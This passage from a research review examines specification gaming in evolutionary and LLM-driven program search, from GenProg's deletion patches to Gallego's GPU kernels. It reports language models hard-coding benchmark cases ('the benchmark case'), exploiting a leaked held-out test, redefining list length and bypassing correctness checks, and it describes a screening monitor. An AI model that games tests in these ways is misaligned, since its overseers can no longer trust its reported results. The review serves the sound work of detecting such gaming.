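They then tried to bring a real genetic algorithm closer to this ideal. In preliminary runs, they put 24 irrelevant bits between neighbouring blocks, raised the population to 2,000 and slowed selection. Hitchhiking fell significantly, but the runs don't show how much each change contributed. On a longer problem with 16 blocks and no spacing, a genetic algorithm with slow selection reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and reached the third level about twice as often.

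In a policy, a hitchhiker could be a connection that does nothing on flat ground but makes the walker trip on a slope. If it sits beside a setting that triggers a score-raising bug, it can spread with that setting. Selection on flat ground would not remove it, just as selection in Moriarty and colleagues' grid did not act on the 17 actions that never affected the score. Exploits could plausibly lead to brittleness this way, but the royal road experiments do not test it. They measured how long the search took, and every hitchhiking zero prevented a higher score on the benchmark itself.

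### Parts that work in many combinations

Evolutionary biologists have made the opposite case, that recombination favours robustness. In 2008 Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues argued that sexual reproduction favours genes that do well in many combinations, a property they called mixability, while asexual reproduction favours the best single combination.

Suppose a walker with hip setting A covers 12 metres with one of ten knee settings and 2 metres with each of the other nine. With hip setting B, it covers 8 metres with any of the ten. If the algorithm copies whole policies, the 12-metre combination wins. If it reshuffles hip and knee settings every generation, and all ten knee settings are equally common, A averages 3 metres and B averages 8, so B tends to spread.

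The same reasoning applies to an exploit that needs several settings at once. Suppose it needs m settings, nobody else in the population has any of them, and uniform crossover produces every child. Each child of the exploiter then inherits the whole exploit with probability (1/2)ᵐ. If tournaments of k candidates choose the parents, the exploiter has about 2k children, so the expected number of intact copies in the next generation is

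2k · (1/2)ᵐ

With k = 2, an exploit that needs one setting doubles in number each generation, as fast as it would by copying. One that needs two settings stays constant in number, and one that needs three falls by half. Recombination therefore works against shortcuts that depend on an exact combination of settings, but does little against those that depend on a single one.

Recombination can break up an exploit that needs several matching settings, but this protection is temporary. Elitism can preserve the original exploiter while its settings become more common, and when two parents share a setting, recombination always passes it on. Recombination also breaks up a sound gait that needs three matching settings just as easily as it breaks up a similar exploit, while a crude trick that survives any mixture spreads.

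Ricardo Azevedo and colleagues tested the biological idea in 2006 by evolving artificial gene networks on a computer. They found that recombination favored networks with genetic robustness, the ability to keep working when genes change. This is probably because a network that tolerates changed genes also tolerates genes from another parent.

However, genetic robustness is tolerance of changes inside the network. It does not necessarily protect a policy against different starting conditions, as with Chrabaszcz and colleagues' Atari policies.

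None of these experiments isolates how recombination affects the brittleness of policies. To do so, a researcher could evolve walkers with and without crossover, using the same benchmark and number of evaluations, and then test them on ground that never influenced selection. The comparison should match walkers with equal fitness on the original ground, since crossover might otherwise change brittleness by making the search faster or slower. A third group could cross each parent with a randomly generated policy, which would disrupt the parent about as much as ordinary crossover but bring in no parts that selection had already favoured. If these walkers turned out as robust as those from ordinary crossover, any benefit of crossover would come from disruption rather than from mixing good parts.

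## Evolved programs that recognise their test cases

A program can treat a single test as a special case, which is hard for a neural network to do. One line of code can check whether an input has a particular size and, if so, run instructions written only for that size. That line changes the score on one test without affecting the others, whereas changing a weight in a network usually alters its response to many inputs. At the extreme, a program can consist only of stored answers to the tests.

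Random mutation rarely produces a condition that recognises a specific test case. If a test uses a particular 32-bit number, a mutation that writes a condition with a random 32-bit constant will match that number about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Older systems for evolving programs therefore found cruder shortcuts, such as deleting code. A language model can copy the number from its prompt into a condition on its first attempt.

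### Repairs that delete the problem

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair software. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg generates patches that delete pieces of the program or copy pieces from one place in it to another. It then recombines and mutates these patches, favouring those that pass more tests.

Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

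In a third run, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the test code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. The deletion affected the scores of the whole population, not just that candidate's descendants. Broken programs now scored as well as a repaired one would have, so selection could no longer favour repairs.

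In 2015, two groups counted how often patches that passed the tests were wrong. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of three systems. The developers of one, GenProg, had reported repairing 55 of the 105 defects they considered.

| System | Search method | Defects reported as repaired | With a patch that passed its tests | With a correct patch |
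|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic programming | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | Deterministic search | 54 | 27 | 3 |

At least half of each system's reported repairs gave wrong output on the tests meant to validate them. Some test scripts checked only the program's exit code, a number that signals whether it ended normally. A program that stopped early with the right code could pass without producing correct output.

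The patches that passed were mostly wrong too. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. If a test fails because lightly tested code crashes, deleting that code removes the crash, and no other test checks for what is missing. Some patches deleted useful features, and others introduced security holes.

For most of the defects, the broken program failed only one test, so GenProg's score could not distinguish a step towards a real repair from a useless change. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a program that only deletes functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, at least as many as any of the three systems. Random search performed much the same as genetic programming, so the tests and the available edits explain these failures more than evolution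 does.

When Qi and colleagues reran the GenProg searches that had produced wrong patches, using corrected scripts and tests that exposed the defects, GenProg found no patches. One likely reason is that its search space held no correct patch for those defects. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's edits could produce only three of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) draws the same conclusion about all three systems, and suggests that they would never have repaired many of the defects they seemed to fix.

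Smith, Barr and colleagues ran a more controlled study in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for six short assignments in a first C course, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from the structure of a model solution. They used one set to repair the programs and the other to test the repairs.

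Patches that passed every test used in the repair often broke something that only the independent tests checked, and they were unlikely to raise the share of those tests that a program passed. Patches were better when the repair used tests that covered more of the program, or tests that a person had written from the specification. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, often worsened programs that already passed most tests.

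The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. Students could see how many tests a submission passed but not what the tests were, and GenProg selects candidates using much the same information. Programmers who see only a count of passed tests can evidently overfit just as a genetic algorithm does.

After these audits, researchers mainly tried to strengthen the tests. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) lists several tools that generate new inputs to expose wrong patches and describes newer attempts to predict from the code itself whether a patch is correct.

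### GPU programs written by language models

*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues that LLM-driven search is particularly well suited to improving the performance of computer systems because such problems have reliable verifiers. Researchers can run each program on predefined workloads and measure how well it does. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, examined how such programs behave on a workload the search never used.

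The programs were kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Ten scientific computing tasks came from an earlier benchmark, Gallego's *Metal-Sci* (2026), and twelve new tasks involved cryptography. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) each worked on the tasks separately, starting from a working but slow kernel.

In every round, the model received the task description, the best kernel so far and detailed results, and wrote a new version. The software ran the new kernel on three configurations that differed mainly in problem size. The kernel's score was the geometric mean of its speeds, each as a share of the hardware's maximum, or zero if any answer was wrong. The new kernel replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

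Each task also had a fourth, held-out configuration, which might use another size, a different prime for the arithmetic or differently distributed data. The kernels could read these settings while running, and the cryptographic task descriptions required the kernels to work for any permitted values. The search never used the held-out result.

In 53 of the 65 completed searches, the final kernel was at least 5 per cent faster than the starting kernel on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30 per cent), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Two of the 16 kernels gave wrong answers there, ten were slower than the starting kernel, and four were about as fast. Most of the ten were 3 to 12 per cent slower, but one took about three times as long and another about four times.

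Gallego also went back to three of the searches and scored each successive best kernel on the held-out configuration. The measured and held-out scores moved together until a shortcut appeared in the code. After that, the measured score kept rising, while the held-out score fell below its starting value or the answers became wrong.

### Four kinds of failure

Gallego sorted the shortcuts into four types. The table gives the speed of one kernel of each type relative to the starting kernel.

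| Type | What the kernel does | Example | Measured configurations | Held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs fast on measured settings and neglects the rest | Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| B | Gives wrong answers on settings the search never ran | LogUp, Gemini | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| C | Has special code for a held-out setting that the task description disclosed | Keccak, Gemini | 10.4× | 15.7× |
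| D | Relies on the statistics of the measured data | Bucket scatter, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |

Type A accounts for nine of the 16 failures. One example comes from the sumcheck task, which is one step of a cryptographic proof. Its computation depends on a number d, which was 2 in all three measured configurations. In the fourth round, Opus added a condition that sent d = 2 to hand-optimised code and every other value to a slower general routine. Its written explanation was that d = 2 was "the benchmark case". The kernel then ran at 8.14 times the original speed. The held-out configuration used d = 3 and a different prime, so it went through the general routine and ran at 0.90 times the original speed.

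GPT-5.5 did something similar with a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits data into waves of different frequencies. The measured cubes had sides of 32, 64 and 128 points. The new kernel switched methods according to size and ran 2.95 times as fast as the original, a larger gain than either of the other models achieved on that task. For sizes without special code, it used a direct method whose work grows as N² for N points, while good methods need work proportional to N log N. At the held-out size of 256, N² is 32 times N log₂ N, and the kernel ran at 0.23 times the original speed.

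One type A kernel contained no such condition. Opus had rewritten a multiplication routine to use a small table of stored values, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast. The measured configurations used the routine three times in each thread. The held-out configuration used it 15 times, which overfilled the processor's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original. Opus never mentioned the held-out configuration in ten rounds of reasoning. Gallego calls this an implicit fingerprint, but a second grader classed it as type D. Type D seems more accurate, because the kernel never checks which configuration it is running on.

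Both type B failures involved code that the search had never run. Gemini's LogUp kernel had a separate routine for a second prime, which only the held-out configuration used, and a constant in that routine was wrong by 5 parts in 2³³ (about 8.6 billion). In a task that draws random samples in several dimensions, Opus wrote separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the values that were measured, and used the 32-dimension version for every other value, which gave wrong answers with 24 dimensions.

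Type D accounts for three failures. The bucket task adds points on a curve to numbered buckets. During the search the points were spread evenly, so Gemini's kernel could safely assign one worker to each bucket. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38 per cent of the points, and the other workers had to wait for the worker handling it. Opus used a different method that also assumed an even spread, and its gain shrank from 8.36 to 1.18. That still counted as a success because the kernel was more than 5 per cent faster than the original.

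The other two failures were harmless. Those kernels were real improvements, but the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, which left nothing to gain.

A language model did the grading, and a second one regraded 21 cases without seeing the first set of grades. They gave the same grade in 15 cases and agreed in 18 on whether the kernel had exploited the benchmark at all.

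The other 37 gains carried over, some of them very large. In LogUp, GPT-5.5 used the right constant where Gemini had used a wrong one, and its kernel was 46 times as fast on the measured configurations and 27 times as fast on the held-out one. But four of the 37 were type C kernels, which passed for a bad reason.

### Removing leaked test details

The descriptions of three cryptographic tasks mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration. The description for Keccak, a hash function, included the name and settings of the variant used in the held-out test. Gemini's kernel checked for exactly those settings and, if it found them, ran fast code written for them. The kernel's high held-out score therefore reflected what the model had read in the description.

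Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the details in the description and once without. With the details, four of the nine kernels had special code for the held-out settings. All four cases disappeared when Gallego removed the details, which is good evidence that the leak caused the special code.

The evidence that the leak inflated the results is weaker. Seven of nine kernels passed the held-out test with the details, and eight of nine passed without them. Gallego emphasises GPT-5.5's kernel for Kyber, an encryption standard. Its held-out speed was 2.31 times the original with the details and 0.68 times without them. On the same task, the other two models did better without the details. Opus's kernel gave wrong answers with them and Gemini's ran at 0.54 times the original speed, but both were more than twice as fast as the original without them. With one search per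 model in each condition, chance could explain any of these changes.

Hiding details of the test cases did not always prevent special-casing. In a task with chains of hashes, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for the held-out width of 32 bytes, which is standard in a published signature scheme, even though its instructions no longer mentioned that width. The special code did no harm because GPT-5.5 had optimised the code for the other widths just as carefully.

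### How many tests would be enough?

Gallego also calculates how far a measured score can be trusted after a search has used it. The calculation assumes that the test configurations are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the program. With probability at least 1 − β, the program's true average score is then no more than r below its measured average, where

r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

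- B is the range of possible scores, from worst to best.
- N is the number of test configurations.
- k is the number of bits of feedback that the search receives. A yes-or-no answer to "did the new program beat the old one?" is one bit.
- β is the chance of error that the experimenter accepts.

The formula combines two facts. For a single program chosen before anyone draws the tests, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that the measured average is too high by more than r:

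exp(−2Nr²/B²)

A search chooses its program after seeing feedback, but k bits of feedback can lead it to at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ different programs. Multiplying the probability by 2ᵏ⁺¹ therefore accounts for every program the search could have reached. Setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

In a search with ten rounds, one bit per round, β = 0.05 and three configurations, the expression under the square root is (11 × 0.693 + 3.00)/6, or 1.77, so r is 1.33B. This guarantee is uninformative, because no score can be too high by more than the whole range B. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would require about 530 configurations.

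Gallego's searches got far more than one bit per round, because the model received the exact speed on every configuration. The table compares the two cases with a program that nobody has optimised against the tests, for which Hoeffding's inequality is enough.

| Feedback used | r with 3 configurations | Configurations needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71B | 150 |
| 10 bits | 1.33B | 530 |
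| 1,920 bits | 14.9B | 67,000 |

Three configurations would be too few to prove much even without a search. Ten comparisons multiply the number of configurations needed by about 3.5, and detailed feedback multiplies it by more than 400. However, the formula describes the worst case, and a score can be right even when the formula guarantees nothing about it. Most of Gallego's kernels did generalise. The three configurations were also chosen by hand rather than at random, so the formula describes an idealised version of the experiment.

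Gallego shows that no proof could give a much smaller r, by constructing a search that inflates its own score at nearly the rate the formula allows. Suppose every test belongs to one of several equally common groups, and a program can recognise the group. The search arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, it tries a program that does well on one group and equally badly on the other, and checks whether this program beats a neutral one. The result shows which group has more tests in the sample. The final program does well on the better-represented group in every pair and badly on the other.

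The program's gains and losses cancel over all possible tests, so on average it is no better than the neutral one. It still scores higher on the sample because the groups it does well on happen to be overrepresented there. In Gallego's simulations with 48 tests and 12 groups, six comparisons are enough to raise the score by about 14 points out of 100. The winner's curse also inflates scores through chance, but here the search builds a program to fit the sample's chance imbalances.

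The proof shows that a search can inflate its score this way whenever programs can recognise their tests. Gallego describes it as showing that such gaming is inevitable, but only experiments can establish whether a particular language model will do it.

### Limits of the kernel experiments

All the kernels ran on one chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and each model searched each task once. If the 53 successes were independent, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 44 per cent. Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches. The sumcheck result recurred almost exactly, with a held-out speed of 0.89 times the original, but through a different shortcut. A kernel that had generalised well did so again. The multiplication search found no improvement the second time, so it couldn't show whether its shortcut would recur.

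The searches also differed from most evolutionary algorithms in having one parent and one child, with no recombination. Gallego did not include a control in which the same models wrote kernels without selection, for example in ten independent attempts.

The models already had a great deal of knowledge, and the prompt explained how the score was calculated. The feedback also listed the result for each measured configuration. In another task, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for certain grid sizes because "the benchmark sizes are already known", according to its own explanation. Selection kept that code, but a model with knowledge of the benchmark might write it without any selection. The experiment therefore does not establish Gallego's claim that selection pressure alone produces the gaming.

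### Exploits in larger searches

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to evolve programs over days, and a single run can generate tens of thousands of them. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. Their paper, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but doesn't give a rate.

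AlphaEvolve cannot change the function that scores its programs, but it can change what that function receives. One mathematician reported that the system had invented a new type of list and redefined "length" for it, so a scoring function that checks the list's length gets whatever number the program supplies. Before each experiment starts, a second language model in the interface checks it for known loopholes. This caught common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the runs, and one user said that experiments that seemed to be going well often involved cheating.

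An exploit of this kind became public in February 2025. The Japanese company Sakana AI had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, and had reported gains of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers tried the published programs and found that some of the gains were not real. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it avoid the check for correct answers.

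An exploit with a very high score can become the parent of most new programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes this danger and a system, Vesper, that screens for exploits. Vesper keeps five separate populations, or islands, of up to five programs each. It picks a parent from the top fifth by score 70 per cent of the time. On an island of five, the top fifth is a single program, so one exploit could be the parent of about 70 per cent of the new programs there. After every 50 programs, each island also copies its best to a neighbouring island.

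To prevent this, a second language model reads each program after scoring and classifies it as either solving the problem or exploiting the scoring. Vesper bars programs flagged as exploits from becoming parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested the system on packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634. Without screening, searches with GPT-5.2-Codex reported scores above ten billion.

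The screening model flagged 7.8 per cent of programs in one version of the experiment and 16.6 per cent in another, but none from a smaller, cheaper model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring more often, but they compared only two models on one problem and don't report how often the screening model was wrong.

It is also unclear whether screening improved the search. Ishibashi and colleagues say it did for the stronger model, but their published scores don't show this. With screening, the best valid scores in the two versions were 2.63110 and 2.63599. Without it, both versions reached 2.63599 after the researchers discarded impossible scores. Each figure is the better of two runs, so an exploit may have ruined the other run without affecting the figure. Screening also used part of a fixed budget, leaving fewer attempts at the problem. Its clearest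 benefit was that the best reported score came from a real packing.

### Designing held-out tests

Gallego draws six rules from the kernel experiments. The first is to check that the task description does not reveal the held-out test. Three of the 12 cryptographic descriptions revealed it.

The test should also be hard to guess. Only a few prime numbers are standard for the type of calculation in the Kyber task, so a program can have special code for every likely one. If the experimenter draws a problem size from 100,000 possible values, a few special cases will almost certainly miss it. Gallego proves a version of this for programs that gain only by naming particular values. Two of the scientific tasks had held-out grids with sides of 192 and 1,536, which caught programs with special code for powers of two. An unpredictable size offers no protection against type D, since the bucket kernels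 did not identify the test, so the experimenter has to vary the data as well.

Forbidding the shortcut in the prompt may not help. The sumcheck instructions prohibited hard-coding the settings. Opus's kernel read d at run time, as required, but then treated d = 2 as a special case. Gallego concludes that such prohibitions don't work, but did not compare prompts with and without them.

Searching the code for conditions that name particular settings takes little effort and catches many kernels of types A and C. It would not have caught the multiplication routine or the wrong constant in LogUp, which showed up only when the kernels ran on new configurations. Those runs must measure speed as well as correctness, because all nine type A kernels gave correct answers on the held-out configuration. Gallego asks researchers to report why each program failed, because a failure rate of 30 per cent includes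 two harmless cases and leaves out four kernels that passed because of a leak.

The formula for r also shows the risk of using a held-out test more than once. If the experimenter looks at the result, changes the search and tests again, the result has become feedback. The same happens when a test exposes a bad patch and is then added to the test suite, as in Qi and colleagues' rerun of GenProg. The added test improves the next search, but judging what that search finds requires a new test.

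*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the two kinds of test apart on a larger scale. Language models repeatedly rewrote the code that lets another model use tools and carry out tasks. They could measure their progress on 160 visible tasks, and the researchers ran 448 others only after each search had ended. All nine models improved the score on the held-out tasks, the best from 29.7 to 46.3. The improvements therefore carried over to new tasks, though these came from the same sources as the visible ones and had a similar range of difficulty. Gallego's test was harder because its held-out configurations deliberately differed from the measured ones.

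## How exploits make policies brittle, and the evidence of failure under new conditions

Gallego could read the shortcuts in the GPU programs' code. A neural network that controls a robot is much harder to read, so evidence that it relies on a quirk usually comes from changing the conditions and measuring the score again. The argument for expecting a lower score runs as follows:

1. The policy's score rests on a benchmark quirk.
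2. The quirk is missing or different where people use the policy.
3. Selection never acted on what the policy does without the quirk.
4. The policy therefore performs worse in use.

If the quirk disappears, the policy's average score falls to its skill, so some loss follows by definition. The share of the score lost depends on how much of it came from skill. The walker that covers 11 metres with a simulator bug and 8 without it loses about a quarter of its distance, while a walker that can only slide loses nearly everything. Selection doesn't prevent a near-total loss, because a policy with a skill of 1 and a quirk value of 10 beats one with a skill of 8 and no exploit.

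Performance drops more sharply on long tasks. Under new conditions, a policy can reach states that never came up in a scored run, and one bad response there can end the run. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending the run, the policy survives 1,000 steps 37 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent, it survives that long about once in 23,000 attempts.

The argument does not apply to every exploit. A quirk can still be present when the policy is used, as the bug that let NERO's agents climb walls by wiggling could have been. A policy can also perform well under conditions that selection never tested. For example, one of the early Centipede programs used no pixels, so changing the game's colours could not have affected it.

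A lower score under new conditions is not enough to show that a policy was exploiting its benchmark, because a policy that exploits nothing can also be brittle.

### What a policy can be robust to

Calling a policy robust says little without naming the change that it tolerates.

| What changes | Example with the walker |
|---|---|
| Starting state | It starts leaning forward or already moving |
| Sensor or action noise | A joint reading is slightly wrong, or a motor delivers too little torque |
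| Physics | Friction, gravity or the weight of a leg is different |
| Layout | The ground has steps and gaps in new places |
| The policy's own parameters | Rounding alters the network's weights |
| Hardware | The policy runs in a physical robot, where several of the other changes happen at once |

A policy can tolerate one of these changes and fail under another. The Centipede program kept scoring when the software randomly repeated its actions, but it would presumably do badly in a version of the game where enemies could easily reach the corner.

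The size of the change matters too. In *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counterpropagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation*, Moshaiov and Zadok (2020) use "robustness" for tolerance of fairly small differences from training, and "generalisation" for success in substantially different situations. They acknowledge that other researchers may use the words interchangeably. They also note that evolutionary robotics, unlike supervised learning, has no accepted method for testing generalisation.

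### Measuring the gap

A useful report gives four scores: the evolved policy's score in the selection conditions, its score in held-out conditions, and both scores for a baseline such as a hand-written controller. The baseline shows whether the held-out conditions are simply harder. In this invented example, an evolved walker loses half its distance when it moves from flat ground to gravel:

| Controller | Flat ground, used in selection | Gravel, held out | Share kept |
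|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved walker | 12 m | 6 m | 50% |
| Baseline X | 8 m | 4 m | 50% |
| Baseline Y | 8 m | 7.6 m | 95% |

If an ordinary controller behaves like X, gravel is hard for controllers in general, and the evolved walker is still the better choice. If it behaves like Y, the evolved walker is brittle, and the ordinary controller is better on gravel despite its lower score on flat ground.

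The score in the selection conditions should come from fresh runs. Otherwise the winner's curse can make a policy look brittle even if the new conditions make no difference.

Held-out scores are also easier to interpret with a baseline and a ceiling. A random policy's score shows how much a policy can score without any skill. The ceiling may be below a perfect score, because some held-out tests may be impossible for any policy to pass.

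### A circuit that depended on its chip

A famous case of an evolved design that depended on its test conditions is the circuit in Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. In the mid-1990s, Thompson evolved this circuit to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells. A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 loaded every candidate onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and rewarded a large difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.

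Engineers normally use such chips for digital circuits, in which a clock gives every component time to settle at 0 or 1. Thompson provided no clock. A signal passes through one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible with 100 cells. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit produced a steady high output for one tone and a steady low output for the other.

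Only 32 cells affected the chip's behaviour, and some had no wired path to the output. When Thompson held those cells at a constant value, the output still got worse. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Selection had rewarded the chip's physical behaviour, including effects that digital designers avoid relying on.

During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 43.0 °C, the output for the higher tone was wrong a small fraction of the time, as was the output for the lower tone at 23.5 °C.

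Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Later tests on a second chip of the same model also showed some loss.

These losses confirm that the circuit depended on its chip and temperature, but it was far from failing completely. Whether the losses matter depends on what the circuit is used for. Thompson imagines such a circuit decoding data from a telephone line, where even brief false outputs could corrupt the data.

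The circuit also did well in conditions that selection had never covered. Evolution had used only two tones, but at the original temperature the output was steadily high from 4.5 to 31.25 kilohertz and steadily low from 0.625 to 1.6 kilohertz. The output therefore switched between low and high at a frequency well away from both original tones. Heating or cooling the chip shifted that frequency, and the circuit made errors only when the shift exceeded this margin.

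Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a more severe failure on modern chips. They evolved a circuit to produce a set number of pulses per second, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third pulsed at about 30 kilohertz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped. The circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

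Whitley and colleagues also ran a hand-designed oscillator on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, or about 6 per cent, so differences between the chips had little effect on an ordinary circuit. The comparison is imperfect because the hand-designed oscillator was a simple loop of cells that did not have to hit a particular frequency, and because they tested only one evolved oscillator in this way. Even on its own chip, the evolved oscillator pulsed irregularly and missed its target by up to 100 pulses per second. They suggest that one second of scoring may have been too short to reward a regular rhythm.

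### Controllers evolved inside a learned simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, measured a much larger gap by evolving controllers inside a neural network that imitated a video game. The game was Take Cover, a scenario from a research version of Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

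The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second network to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. CMA-ES then evolved a controller with 1,088 parameters, using the second network as a simulator in place of the real game.

Early controllers found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or that made a fireball vanish as it began to form. The real game has no such flaw. Dharna and colleagues describe this behaviour as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

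Two features of the design made the exploit easier to find. The first was that the controller received the simulator's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The second was that the simulator had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reached.

The simulator sampled each next frame from a range of possible frames, and a temperature setting controlled how random this choice was. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and ran them in 100 real games. The ± figures show the spread of scores between games.

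| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | Not reported | 210 ± 108 |

At temperatures of 0.10 and 0.50, the controllers got almost perfect scores in the simulator but did slightly worse than a random policy in the real game. At 0.10, however, they didn't need a special manoeuvre to score well. The simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100. Selection therefore did not favour controllers that could dodge, and any other search method would have had the same problem.

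At higher temperatures, the monsters fired and exploits worked less reliably, so selection began to favour dodging. The best controller averaged 1,092 in the real game, well above the top score of 820 on the public leaderboard at the time. Raising the temperature further, to 1.30, made the simulator too hard and lowered the real score, but made the results more consistent.

The controller evolved at a temperature of 1.15 scored 174 points more in the real game than in the simulator, but it may still have exploited the simulator. High temperatures make simulated fireballs move unpredictably and sometimes kill the player for no visible reason, and this extra difficulty could hide a gain from an exploit. Scoring a baseline policy in the simulator at each temperature would help separate the two effects. The figures also don't show how much the result would change if the researchers evolved another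 controller at the same temperature.

### Failures without a known exploit

Controllers can fail just as badly when nothing is wrong with the simulator. In the pole-balancing task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright and the cart from running off the end of its track. In *Evolving Genes to Balance a Pole*, Nicolau, Schoenauer and Banzhaf (2010) evolved controllers modelled on networks of genes that regulate one another. A run succeeded when a controller balanced the pole for 120,000 time steps, or 40 simulated minutes, from a random starting state.

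All 50 runs succeeded in each version of the experiment. Nicolau and colleagues then tested each winner from 625 other starting states, where it had to balance the pole for only 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. No controller could succeed from at least 168 of these states, so even a perfect one could handle at most 457.

The controller's output was the level of a simulated protein. In one version, the cart moved right if the level was above a half and left otherwise. In the other, it moved right if the level was rising and left if it was falling. The researchers also tried two ways of creating the initial genomes.

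| Output that set the push | Initial genomes | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein level | Random | 3 | 194 | 422 |
| Protein level | Copied and mutated | 23 | 237 | 416 |
| Change in protein level | Random | 0 | 63 | 359 |
| Change in protein level | Copied and mutated | 7 | 77 | 187 |

The median of 194 starts is about 42 per cent of the 457 that might be solvable. The version that used the change in protein level found solutions faster, but those solutions worked from far fewer starts. Its protein level could easily drop to zero and stay there, and the controller then kept repeating its last push.

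Each random start was a fair example of the task, so these controllers had overfitted rather than exploited a quirk. Once a controller has steadied the pole, the rest of a forty-minute balancing test probably adds few new situations, so testing it for twenty seconds from each of many starts can reveal more.

Other experiments also show that controllers cope better with new conditions when they evolved under varied ones. In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) used a harder pole-balancing task with two poles, sloping ground and friction, and tested the evolved controllers in 1,000 random conditions. Controllers evolved on a fixed set of conditions did worse than those whose conditions changed between generations, even when each group used the number of trials that suited it best. *Evolving generalist controllers to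 handle a wide range of morphological variations* (2023) reports a similar pattern when the controlled body changes: controllers evolved on only a few body shapes specialised in them and did poorly on others.

Moshaiov and Zadok evolved networks to steer a small simulated robot through a maze with 13 targets and four starting points. The robot had eight sensors for walls and eight for targets. They then tested it in a maze with very different walls, one starting point and a single distant target.

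None of the ordinary feed-forward networks that had evolved to reach targets reached the one in the new maze. Another type of network succeeded. It sorted the sensor readings into nine groups, then chose an action for each group. In the original maze, the sorting networks had a median score of 2.1 for reaching targets, against 1.8 for the ordinary networks. The two types had equal median scores for fast, straight movement away from walls. It would therefore have been hard to predict from the original scores that the ordinary networks would fail completely in the new maze.

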